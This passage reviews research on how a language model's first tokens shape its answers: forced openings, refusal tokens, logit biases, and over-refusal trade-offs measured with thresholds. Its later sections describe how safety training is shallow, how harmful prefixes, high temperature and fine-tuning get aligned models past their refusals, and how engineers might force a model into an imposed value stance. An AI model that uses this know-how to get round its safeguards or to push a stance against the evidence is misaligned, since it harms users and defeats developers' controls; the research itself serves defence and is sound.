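Here pₜ and p′ₜ are the next-token distributions under the two first words, mₜ is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Jₜ is zero when the first word makes no difference at that position. The first word had little effect at most positions in a trace and a much larger effect at a few, with the 10 percent of positions with the highest Jₜ accounting for 69 to 82 percent of the total.

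The researchers then stopped the model from attending to the first token at these sensitive positions. On the mathematics problems, this shrank the difference in length between traces that opened with "First" and those that opened with "Okay" by 51 to 96 percent. In another test, they kept "First" as the opening but sampled at the sensitive positions from the probabilities the model would have had after "Okay". The traces became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The results were less consistent on programming tasks. All three models learned from the same teacher, so other model families may behave differently.

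A forced "Yes" also remains in the text, so it could still influence the model several paragraphs later and help the answer keep its stance. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues measured length and correctness, and the openings they used took no side.

### When a first token raises accuracy

Training can itself discover a useful first token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), the researchers left a model's weights unchanged and trained only a vector to add to its activations, using a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. When they added the vector at the last layer, no later layer could process it. Its effect is then approximately a fixed logit bias for each token:

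z′ᵥ = zᵥ + uᵥ · s

Here, s is the trained vector and uᵥ is the list of weights the model uses to compute the logit of token v. The bias applies at every position, but it mostly changed the first token, where it made "To" more likely.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this single vector closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and the fully trained one. The researchers then removed the vector and added "To" after each prompt, so that the model had to continue from it. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the favoured token was "Step" and the effect was weaker. With greedy decoding, however, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbed later tokens.

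Forcing "To" as the first token improved one model's performance in mathematics, while the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse after "To" or "First" than after "Okay" or "Alright". Both results can hold because the benefit of forcing a token depends, as with stances, on what the model would otherwise have written. An opening that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another.

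Unlike "To", the cues that Sok and colleagues used for factual questions hint at the answer, because each was the first token of the correct answer. Even these cues turned between 4 and 37 percent of the models' correct answers into wrong ones, with the highest rate in the smallest model, although every model gained more than three correct answers for each one it lost. Some models also kept writing when the cue was already the whole answer. A Llama model, for example, sometimes extended "Cow" to "Cowpox".

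Sok and colleagues also found that models followed the start of an incorrect answer just as readily as the start of a correct one. A model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, for instance, might receive the start of "Paris" or the start of "London". The researchers matched the two starts by type of answer and by the probability the model assigned them, and used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely candidates. The four models changed their original answer in 60 to 83 percent of cases after the correct start and in 63 to 89 percent after the incorrect one.

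The models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60 to 67 percent of questions, but this signal was too weak for them to find the correct start unaided. When Llama-3.1-8B searched over 36 possible first characters, the gain was about as small as with an ordinary search method, because the model usually chose its own wrong start.

On a value question, a fluent continuation is poor evidence that the forced stance is good. Greater confidence might show that the stance is closer to what the model would have written anyway, but not that it is better justified.

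### Rules that keep the correct answer available

Some constraints cannot lower accuracy, at least in theory. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, considered a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to write its answer. Suppose that a rule bans some tokens but still allows the correct answer A. The probability of A under the rule is

P′(A | x, r) = P(A | x, r) / Z

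where x is the prompt, r is the finished reasoning, and Z is the product, over the steps of writing A, of the total probability of the tokens that the rule allows. Z can't exceed 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. If the rule applies only to the first token and removes 20 percent of the probability, Z is 0.8, and a correct answer with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.50.

The proof fails if the rule excludes the correct answer, because that answer's probability drops to zero. The proof also assumes that the correct answer is one exact string. If several wordings are correct and the rule bans the most likely one, accuracy can fall.

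In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of four names, and a rule required the answer to have exactly four letters. Without the rule, one model correctly listed a, a, d and y in its reasoning but then answered "aaday". With the rule, it answered "aady". Adding this rule to a rule on format raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 53.6 to 71.0 percent in one set-up.

The guarantee does not cover constraints on the reasoning, because these can exclude good reasoning as well as bad. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally improved their accuracy on mathematics, but Qwen3.5-4B did 6.6 percent worse on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model and the task, and that finding a helpful opening may require knowledge that nobody has in advance.

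A small experiment on film reviews is closer to banning "No" on a moral question. The researchers told four models to classify each review as "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was 82 to 95 percent without the ban and 76 to 86 percent with it, a drop of 6 to 9 points, so the models usually expressed the same judgment in another word. Banning "No" may likewise change how a model words its disagreement more than whether it disagrees. However, the film test allowed words for both judgments, whereas a ban on "No" removes an option from only one side.

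### Answers fixed before the reasoning

A forced verdict partly resembles an answer that a diffusion language model settles too early. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps rather than from left to right, so they can fix the final answer before the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order affects accuracy in *Answer First, Reason Later*.

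The first experiment compared ordinary decoding with a rule that let the model, LLaDA-8B, fill only blanks near the leftmost remaining one. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, the rule raised accuracy from 76.9 to 82.5 percent. When the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, the rule raised accuracy from 74.3 to 83.2 percent. Without the rule, the instruction lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 74.3 percent and raised the share of responses in which the model fixed its answer before most of the reasoning from 15.9 to 24.5 percent, so asking for reasoning did not ensure that it came before the answer.

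With the prompt that lacked the added instruction, the rule corrected 59.5 percent of the errors in which the answer had come first and 16.4 percent of the other errors. But this difference might arise because the questions on which the model settles early are also easier to correct. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test on 640 multiple-choice questions. They reserved one blank for the answer letter and prevented the model from filling it until about halfway through. For comparison, they delayed a single reasoning token that the model would have filled at about the same time.

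| Model | Correct when a reasoning token waits | Correct when the answer waits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer raised all three models' scores by 2 to 14 points. This suggests that committing to an answer early can itself cause errors, even when the model chooses the answer.

Early answers also waste space. On MATH-500, the two LLaDA models spent most of a short response on reasoning that they filled in after fixing the answer. In LLaDA-8B, filling blanks from left to right improved accuracy by 9.3 points with 256 blanks but only 0.4 points with 1,024, when the model wrote most of its reasoning before its answer. On harder problems, an early answer seems to hurt accuracy most when the response is short.

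These results give only a rough idea of how much accuracy a left-to-right model would lose with a forced "Yes". The diffusion models generated their own early answers, which were often right, and the researchers could improve those answers by delaying them, but delay would not improve a forced verdict.

### When a norm overrides the evidence

Moral norms can also make a model misread facts. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,032 pairs of questions in which the evidence is the same but the person's group differs. In one pair, parents are looking for a babysitter. One version says they distrust a transgender woman because she has been a bad influence on their children, and the other says they distrust a man for the same reason. The model has to answer whether that person is untrustworthy with children, and the evidence supports "yes" in both versions.

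The researchers use the term misfired alignment for cases where a model accepts the evidence against the man but rejects it against the transgender woman. They measure it as

rate = (pairs right on the contrast and wrong on the stereotyped twin) / (pairs right on the contrast)

The rate of this error was 17.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Across 25 models, it ranged from 4.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 18.9 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Seven human annotators never made the error on the 512 questions they worked through.

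Some of these failures could be ordinary inconsistency, which would also produce the opposite error. GPT-5.4 failed only on the stereotyped twin in about 12 percent of all pairs and made the opposite error, failing only on the contrast question, in about 4 percent, which suggests that the stereotype mattered. GPT-5.4-nano made the opposite error more often, so its high failure rate is weaker evidence of misfired alignment.

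The pair would not count towards the rate if a model applied the same caution to both people. A cautious model might answer "no" because the parents could be wrong about the babysitter, which arguably makes "yes" too strong an answer.

Deng and colleagues then put a normative sentence before the stereotyped question, saying "It is not okay to assume" that members of the group have the trait. The rate rose by 64.3 points for a small Llama model, by 17.4 points for GPT-5.4, to 35 percent, and by only 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7. The evidence in the story had not changed, so the general norm alone made many models disregard it. However, the researchers did not add a matching sentence to the contrast question, so the test does not show whether the effect is specific to stereotyped groups or whether any such warning pushes a model towards "no".

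The experiment is only indirect evidence about value openings, because it put the normative sentence in the prompt and did not force any part of the answer. The models also gave one-word verdicts instead of arguments. A forced opening such as "It is not okay to assume" might still distort a model's reading of the evidence in the same way.

To find where the errors arise, the researchers also read the preferred answer at each layer of three open models for 30 failed pairs. In 50 to 97 percent of these pairs, the middle layers favoured "yes" before the final layer produced "no". None of the 30 control pairs showed this switch. Forcing "Yes" would override the final layer's choice and might let the model use evidence it had already processed.

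However, these questions are a poor test of that idea because the correct answer is always "yes". Forcing that answer would give a perfect score even if the model's answer did not depend on the story. A fair test would need just as many stories in which the evidence clears the person and the correct answer is "no".

### Starting the work or stating the result

The openings "To" and "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy by starting a worked solution, which helps when the model would otherwise begin less productively. The first token of a factual answer instead states part of the result, so it helps only if that result is correct. A forced "Yes" to "Is eating meat wrong?" also states a result, but there is no answer key to check it against.

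The gains in accuracy do not carry over to value questions. An engineer who tries twenty openings and keeps the one that most often leads to the chosen stance is selecting for agreement with that stance, regardless of the quality of the argument.

The way a first token affects later text probably carries over to answers about values. The same word can help one model and harm another, and its influence can last for hundreds of tokens. An opening that takes no side can still change how much a model reasons, so an experimenter who uses "The" as a neutral control should compare the answers' length as well as their stance. This matters most when the forced token opens the reasoning trace. If "Yes" replaces "Okay" there, the model might reason less and consider fewer objections, although Liu and colleagues did not test "Yes".

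The harm to factual accuracy may carry over too. To test this, researchers could make the model argue from a forced "Yes" that eating meat is wrong, then ask it whether beef contains vitamin B12 and whether most vegetarians live longer than people who eat meat. More errors than in the unconstrained baseline, especially errors that favour the imposed side, would show that the stance had distorted the model's factual answers.

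Encouraging good reasoning conflicts with steering the model toward a chosen stance. An opening such as "To decide whether eating meat is wrong," prompts the model to work through the question but doesn't set its answer, whereas "Yes" indicates an answer before any reasoning.

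## Using the first token to change when a model refuses

A model's first few words often show whether it will answer a request, because refusals tend to begin alike. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, collected Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals of 50 harmful requests. All of them began with "I", and 96 percent began with "I cannot fulfill".

Newer models vary more in how they begin a refusal. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models with reasoning switched off. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". Across all the prompts, a list of known refusal openings matched about 80 percent of that model's refusals and 92 percent of refusals from all seven models combined. Most of the rest deflected the request, objected to it or declined in unlisted words. Only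 31 of 8,512 refusals began as if the model were complying.

In all seven models, a linear classifier using the activations at the prompt's last token predicted refusal almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.992) before the model had written anything, so the opening words do not cause the refusal on their own. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* describes a similar probe at the first token of the answer, which was right 93.1 percent of the time. Changing the activations there could reverse the model's decision.

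The wording of a refusal is also less stable than the refusal itself. When Howard and colleagues raised Qwen2.5's temperature from 1 to 2 on harmful requests that it refuses under greedy decoding, the share of answers with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5 to 47.3 percent. The model mostly declined in other ways instead, and the share of answers that coherently complied rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent.

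### A token trained for the purpose

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with two tokens used only to mark whether a response is a refusal. They put a refusal token in front of every training response that declined and a response token in front of all the others. The model learned to write one of the two tokens first and then to refuse or answer accordingly.

The training data combined ordinary conversations with about 10,000 refusals of five kinds of request: unsafe requests, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, tasks the model cannot perform, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. About 1,000 borderline examples resembled these requests but should be answered.

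When someone uses the model, the program computes the probability of the refusal token and writes that token if

p(refusal token | x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold produces more refusals, and changing it requires no retraining. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Request | Should the model decline? | Probability of the refusal token |
|---|---|---|
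| How do I forge a prescription? | Yes | 0.95 |
| What is this company's share price right now? | Yes, it has no live data | 0.40 |
| What is your happiest childhood memory? | Yes, it has none | 0.15 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | No | 0.30 |
| What was the share price on 3 March 2015? | No | 0.12 |
| How do I bake bread? | No | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model declines only the request about forgery. It fails to decline two others that it should, but it makes no over-refusals (declining requests it should answer). At 0.25, it also correctly declines the question about the current share price, but wrongly declines the one about Python. At 0.1, it declines all three requests that it should decline and two of the three that it should answer.

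Plotting the share of correct refusals against the share of over-refusals at each threshold gives a trade-off curve. A model without the token has only one point on the graph, and moving it requires retraining on a different mix of data. When the training data included borderline examples, the curve for the model with the token lay above the results without it, so the operator could get more correct refusals at the same rate of over-refusal.

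A threshold is closely related to a logit bias. If decoding is greedy and the model can only write one of the two tokens, a threshold of τ has the same effect as adding

b = ln((1 − τ) / τ)

to the logit of the refusal token. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a bias of about 2.2.

### What the token and the borderline examples contributed

The main test had 1,000 questions that the model should refuse and 379 borderline questions that it should answer. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched hand labels on about 91 percent of a sample of 150.

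| Added to the ordinary conversations | Token | F1 | Borderline questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.644 | 1.3% |
| Refusals | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals | Refusal token | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | Refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | Five category tokens | 0.935 | 11.6% |

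These results use ordinary sampling, without a threshold. F1 combines precision P (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall R (the share of questions to refuse that the model refused):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because most of the questions called for a refusal, a model that refused everything would still score about 0.84 on this measure. The last column is more informative about over-refusal. Adding the borderline examples cut refusals of borderline questions from 32.9 to 13.3 percent in the model with the token, while the token without those examples did not reduce over-refusal.

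Borderline examples also stop refusals from spreading to other subjects. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. It then refused about 15 percent of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. When they added an equal number of answerable questions about dated events, this increase disappeared.

The token did not visibly harm general ability. The average score on a set of standard benchmarks was 61.6 percent without it and 62.0 percent with it.

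With five tokens, an operator can make the model stricter about one kind of request without making it much stricter about others. Setting a threshold of 0.1 for only two categories raised refusals from 85.2 to 90.1 percent for humanizing requests and from 85.6 to 93.6 percent for questions without a determinate answer. The model refused 11.9 percent of borderline questions, up from 11.6 percent, whereas with a single refusal token and the same threshold it refused 22.8 percent. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

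### How often the answer follows the token

After the refusal token, the judge classed 1,019 of 1,048 answers as refusals (97 percent). After the response token, it classed 277 of 323 as responses (86 percent). So even a token that the model learned for this purpose does not always determine whether it refuses.

These figures probably overstate how well forcing the token would work, because the model chose each token itself, usually on questions where it fitted. In a test closer to forcing, the researchers switched off the refusal token on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes safe ones with alarming wording. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 16.4 to 5.6 percent, but refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 90.5 to 63.5 percent, so turning the token off is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. Even after an opening that it had learned to follow with an answer, the model still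 refused most of the unsafe prompts.

Not refusing can also make the model's answer worse. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model writes the refusal token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high threshold, it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

### Forcing a token on every request

Other researchers have used openings that a model already produces, without training it. The method of Gu and colleagues is the closest to a pure first-token constraint. They collected two refusals to each of 36 harmful requests and counted how often each first token appeared. They then sampled the first token of every answer according to these frequencies and let the model write the rest. The method has no step for deciding when to intervene, so it treats a question about wrapping presents the same way as a request for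 a weapon.

This works because "I" can begin either kind of answer. Asked how to wrap a present neatly, Llama 2 continued "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. On 800 varied instructions, GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity. The average fell from 4.11 to 4.05 for Llama 2 and from 4.03 to 3.91 for Vicuna-7B, the other model tested. The researchers did not count over-refusals separately, so a few refusals of harmless requests could be hidden in those averages. They acknowledge that the method gets in the way when a user needs an answer to begin with particular words.

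Forcing a longer refusal opening lowered Llama 2's average rating much more than forcing one token did. The rating fell by about 11 percent with two tokens and by 23.5 percent with four. Two tokens made the model no safer than one, and four made it only slightly safer. After "I", the model can still answer or refuse depending on the request, whereas "I cannot fulfill" leaves little room for anything but a refusal.

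SafeDecoding, an earlier method, shifts the probabilities of the first two tokens of every answer towards those of a safety-trained version of the model. Howard and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2. On one set of prompts, it raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 86.3 percent under ordinary sampling to 99.7 percent, but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 88.1 to 33.9 percent.

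Gu and colleagues also tried a neutral first token, "Hi", on harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. In Vicuna, the share of answers without a recognisable refusal fell from 88 percent to 46 percent with "Hi" and to 6 percent with the refusal tokens. In Llama 2, the share stayed at 18 percent with "Hi" and fell to zero with the refusal token. Replacing a model's usual first token with a neutral one can therefore have a large effect in one model and none in another.

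### Checking the request first

Intervening only on suspicious requests leaves the model's answers to other requests unchanged. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi check each request by calculating gradients, which show how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. An earlier method, GradSafe, relies on the observation that unsafe requests paired with the answer "Sure" produce similar gradients.

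Chiniya and colleagues add a second anchor, "Sorry". They pair the incoming request with each word in turn and measure how closely the resulting gradient points in the same direction as the gradients of known unsafe requests. To set up the comparison, they need only ten safe and ten unsafe examples. The program flags a request if

s(Sure) > t(Sure) and s(Sorry) > t(Sorry)

where s is the similarity for each anchor and t is its threshold. It then begins the answer with one or two tokens of a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there.

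The researchers report 52 percent fewer false positives than GradSafe at comparable recall, but their results support this on only one of three datasets. Based on the published rates, their method wrongly flagged 15 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 32 for GradSafe, while recall fell from 95 to 91 percent. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it wrongly flagged 129 of 4,717 harmless prompts, compared with 79 for GradSafe, while recall rose from 66 to 73 percent. The third dataset contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure over-refusal.

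If the first threshold stays the same, adding a second condition cannot increase the number of flagged requests. The increase on ToxicChat therefore suggests that the "Sure" test was looser than GradSafe's. The researchers did not test the model's general ability. Requests that pass the check go to the unchanged model, with a delay of 13 to 18 milliseconds, so any loss of ability should come from harmless requests that the check wrongly flags.

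### Checking the model's own answer first

In refusal-gated decoding, the model itself determines whether to refuse. The method addresses a side effect of high temperatures, which make a model more likely to answer requests it would refuse under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, the seven models Howard and colleagues tested still refused an average of 91.9 percent of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding.

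The program first lets the model write greedily and, after each token, compares the text with the list of refusal openings. If the text no longer matches any of them, the program discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt. If the text keeps matching, the user receives the greedy refusal. For a harmless request, the program usually discards one to three tokens.

The method, which forces no token, preserved 98.3 percent of greedy refusals and added 2 to 4 percent to the typical response time. At least 98.1 percent of the requests that a model would answer greedily still went to ordinary sampling. Because none of the discarded text remains, those answers have exactly the same probabilities as without the method, so the model's general ability on those requests cannot change.

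The method can still make over-refusal worse. It returns every greedy refusal, including mistaken ones, and the model sometimes also refuses when it samples an answer to one of the remaining requests. Across the models and datasets, the share of harmless requests answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than with direct sampling. The largest drop was in one of the Gemma models, from 76.6 to 68.5 percent.

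### Why a refusal is an easier target than a stance

These safeguards mostly rely on what the model already tends to do. Refusal-gated decoding restores a choice the model would have made at a lower temperature. Forcing "I" gives a safety-trained model a familiar opening, after which it declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Someone imposing a value stance wants the same conclusion whatever the model would otherwise have concluded, so they can't use a token that leaves the choice to the model.

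A refusal also ends almost as soon as it begins, because the model has nothing left to argue after "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A refusal opening can even make a model without safety training decline. If an answer opens with "Yes, eating meat is wrong", the model has to defend that claim for several paragraphs and can reverse it in any of them. The same refusal opening also works for almost any request, while the meaning of "Yes" depends on the question.

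Refusals are also easier to tune than answers to value questions, which have no answer key. Jain and colleagues could look for the best threshold because their test set labeled which questions the model should refuse.

### Questions on which the model takes no side

Models often decline to take sides on disputed questions but still discuss them. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a user asked for the model's personal opinion on climate change. The model wrote the token for humanizing requests, said it had no personal opinions, and then described the scientific evidence and consensus. Without the token, it left out the disclaimer. Answers that give a disclaimer and then discuss the question account for many of the cases in which the model wrote a refusal token but the judge recorded a response.

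None of these studies forced a stance on such a question. Judging from the example, the model might argue for the imposed side, or it might write "Yes, many people believe that, but as an AI I don't have personal opinions" and then present both sides.

In this invented example, the question is "Is eating meat wrong?" and the model usually takes no side.

| Final position | No constraint | "Yes" forced | "No" forced |
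|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is wrong | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Eating meat is not wrong | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| No side taken | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Forcing "Yes" makes the target stance 48 points more common. Of these, 42 come from answers that would have taken no side and only 6 from answers that would have defended eating meat. Forcing "No" works nearly as well in the other direction, so the forced token mainly stops the model from staying neutral.

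Suppressing one form of neutrality may bring out another. When Jain and colleagues blocked the token for humanizing requests, the model still refused many of them under other categories. It could decline a request for investment advice because it had no current prices or could not see the user's portfolio. Similarly, if an operator bans "As an AI", the model may begin with "People disagree about this" instead.

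The effect of forcing a "Yes" also depends on why the model declines. If a model takes no side on eating meat because its developer trained it to stay out of moral disputes, a forced "Yes" overrides that policy but can still lead to a reasonable argument. If someone asks whether a minister was right to resign this morning, the model may decline because it doesn't know what happened. A forced "Yes" would then push it to defend the resignation, probably with invented reasons.

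## Whether the effect is robust, and what later interventions add

Refusals are the clearest case of a short opening determining a whole answer, and safety researchers have tested most thoroughly how long such an effect lasts and how to extend it. They mostly studied harmful requests, not disputed questions, so applying their results to value stances is an inference.

### Where aligned and base models differ

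The idea of shallow alignment comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared aligned models with their base models token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when P gives a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. In an invented example, an aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.90 as the first token of its answer, and its base model gives it 0.10. If all other tokens count as one, the divergence is about 1.76. A hundred tokens later, the aligned model gives the next token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.90, so the divergence is about 0.02.

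Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model. At each token of those answers, they computed the divergence between the predictions of an aligned model and those of a model without safety training. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, when the two models' predictions were close.

They also tested the reverse case by giving base models the opening of a refusal and letting them continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the finished answers harmful.

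| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the aligned versions scored 0 and 2.1 percent, so a few supplied words made the base models score about as safe as the aligned ones. The judge looked only for harmful content, so a base model that rambled would also have scored well. The shorter opening "I apologize" worked less well, probably because it can still continue as something like "I apologize for the delay".

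If a model's safety depends on the first words of its answer, it fails when the answer starts differently. Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to training. People who write example answers hardly ever start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself writes, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would have to recover from.

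### Why training changes later tokens less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (June 2026) give a mathematical account of the same pattern in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from language models' tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, each text has a position after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

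The intuition comes from the usual training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the token the model should write. The derivative of this loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.10 at the start of a refusal, training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.90. If the model gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.01, so training on that later token changes the model very little.

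The theorem extends this to a whole training run:

1. At a late position, one token has a probability p above 1 − ε, so small changes in the logits barely move the probabilities. If A is the table of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, the sum of its squared entries is at most 1 − p², which is below 2ε.
2. The model's weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights have a size of at most C, the derivatives of the probabilities have a size below C · √(2ε).
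3. The gradient of the training loss is a sum over positions, so late positions contribute little to it. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
4. A training step therefore changes the late probabilities only slightly, and the late tokens remain nearly as predictable as before. The margin ε grows from one step to the next by a limited amount:

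εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C · √(2εₖ) · η · g + (B / 2) · η² · g²

5. The argument then repeats for a fixed number of steps. If the steps are small enough, the total change at each late position stays below a limit chosen in advance.

In the formula, η is the learning rate, g is the size of the loss gradient, and B bounds the second derivatives of the probabilities.

The proof assumes that C, B and g stay bounded throughout training. It also assumes a cap on the total update, which limits how far the weights can move, so the theorem does not cover heavy training. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the early tokens and prove only that the late ones change little.

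The near-certainty assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Lyu and colleagues checked it on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, since ordinary language has many ways to say the same thing. But with an ε of 0.5, the bound in the first step is 1, which any probabilities satisfy. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism but does not prove that any particular model is shallow.

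The mechanism may also be weaker for values. Refusals are formulaic, while an argument about eating meat can go several ways in every paragraph, which makes its later tokens harder to predict. By the same reasoning, training on such arguments should change more of the answer. A model's usual moral position might then be harder to change by forcing the first token than its refusals are. This is an inference from the theorem, and Lyu and colleagues did not test it.

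Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that the evidence for shallow alignment holds for particular models and test settings. It does not establish that all aligned models share one shallow structure, that alignment training changes only style, or that safety is only a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

### Training models to recover later in an answer

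The most direct remedy is to train a model on answers that contain harmful text and then return to a refusal. Qi and colleagues put the harmful text at the start of their training examples. Lyu and colleagues tried a short harmful passage at many points in a refusal, picked the point where the model was most likely to continue harmfully, and trained it to resume refusing from there.

They compared both methods with ordinary training on refusals. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer when the answer already contained a harmful passage of 25 or 100 tokens.

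| Training | 25 tokens, at the start | 25 tokens, further in | 100 tokens, at the start | 100 tokens, further in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% | 2.7% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

Models that learned to recover at the start of an answer could only partly do so at later positions. Models that learned to recover at any point did well further in, but about a fifth of their answers still failed after a long passage at the start. With a 25-token passage at the start, a Gemma model gave harmful answers 13.8 percent of the time under the second method, compared with 7.1 percent under the first.

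*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested how far into a harmful text the protection from the first method lasts. After 500 tokens of harmful text, a Gemma-2-9B model with this training refused in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model refused in at most 1.3 percent. The protection weakened steadily as the harmful text grew longer. Only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions reduced the refusal rate after 100 tokens of harmful text from 90 to 10 percent. In a Llama 2 model, the recovery training also increased over-refusal.

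Training of this kind could make first-token constraints on values less effective. A model that has learned to abandon text that conflicts with its training might also abandon a forced "Yes" that conflicts with its usual position, and so revert to that position more often. It is unknown whether recovery from harmful text carries over to opinions the model does not usually express.

### Protecting safety-related tokens during fine-tuning

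Fine-tuning an aligned model for a particular task can weaken its refusals, even when the training data are harmless. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, try to prevent this by protecting a small part of the vocabulary. They had the aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful questions, and at every position compared its probability for each token with the base model's. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average increase "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and the comma.

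To check whether these tokens matter, the researchers added 5 to their logits at every step, which multiplies their odds by about 148. This cut the share of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. The same bias on random tokens had almost no effect. Banning the 50 tokens raised the share by only 8 percentage points, presumably because other words can also express a refusal. The positive bias may be less useful than its result suggests, since a model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" at every step might write text that is harmless only because it makes little sense.

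During fine-tuning, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L(task) + λ · L(safety)

L(safety) is a KL divergence between the original aligned model and the model in training, calculated only over the 50 tokens, with more weight on the most important ones. It does not constrain the other tokens. In the main tests, λ was 3 and a tenth of the training examples were harmful.

| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, protected | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, protected |
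|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.7% | 80.9% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Judging film reviews | 95.9% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| Sorting news by topic | 89.9% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 13.5% |

The intervention lowered accuracy by about 1 to 3 points. Protection was incomplete, because the share of harmful answers stayed above the 7 percent measured before fine-tuning. Results also varied by model. After training on mathematics, the harmful share was zero for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.5 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

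The small number of tokens emphasized in the title reduced harmful answers less than other parts of the method did. In the news task, a penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73 percent of answers harmful. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered this only to 69 percent, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5 percent. The biggest drop, to 10.5 percent, came from changing the reference. The aligned model's predictions become less safe when it reads a harmful training example, so the researchers mixed in the predictions it makes without seeing the user's request. Finally, reducing this correction at later positions raised the rate to 13.5 percent but improved accuracy.

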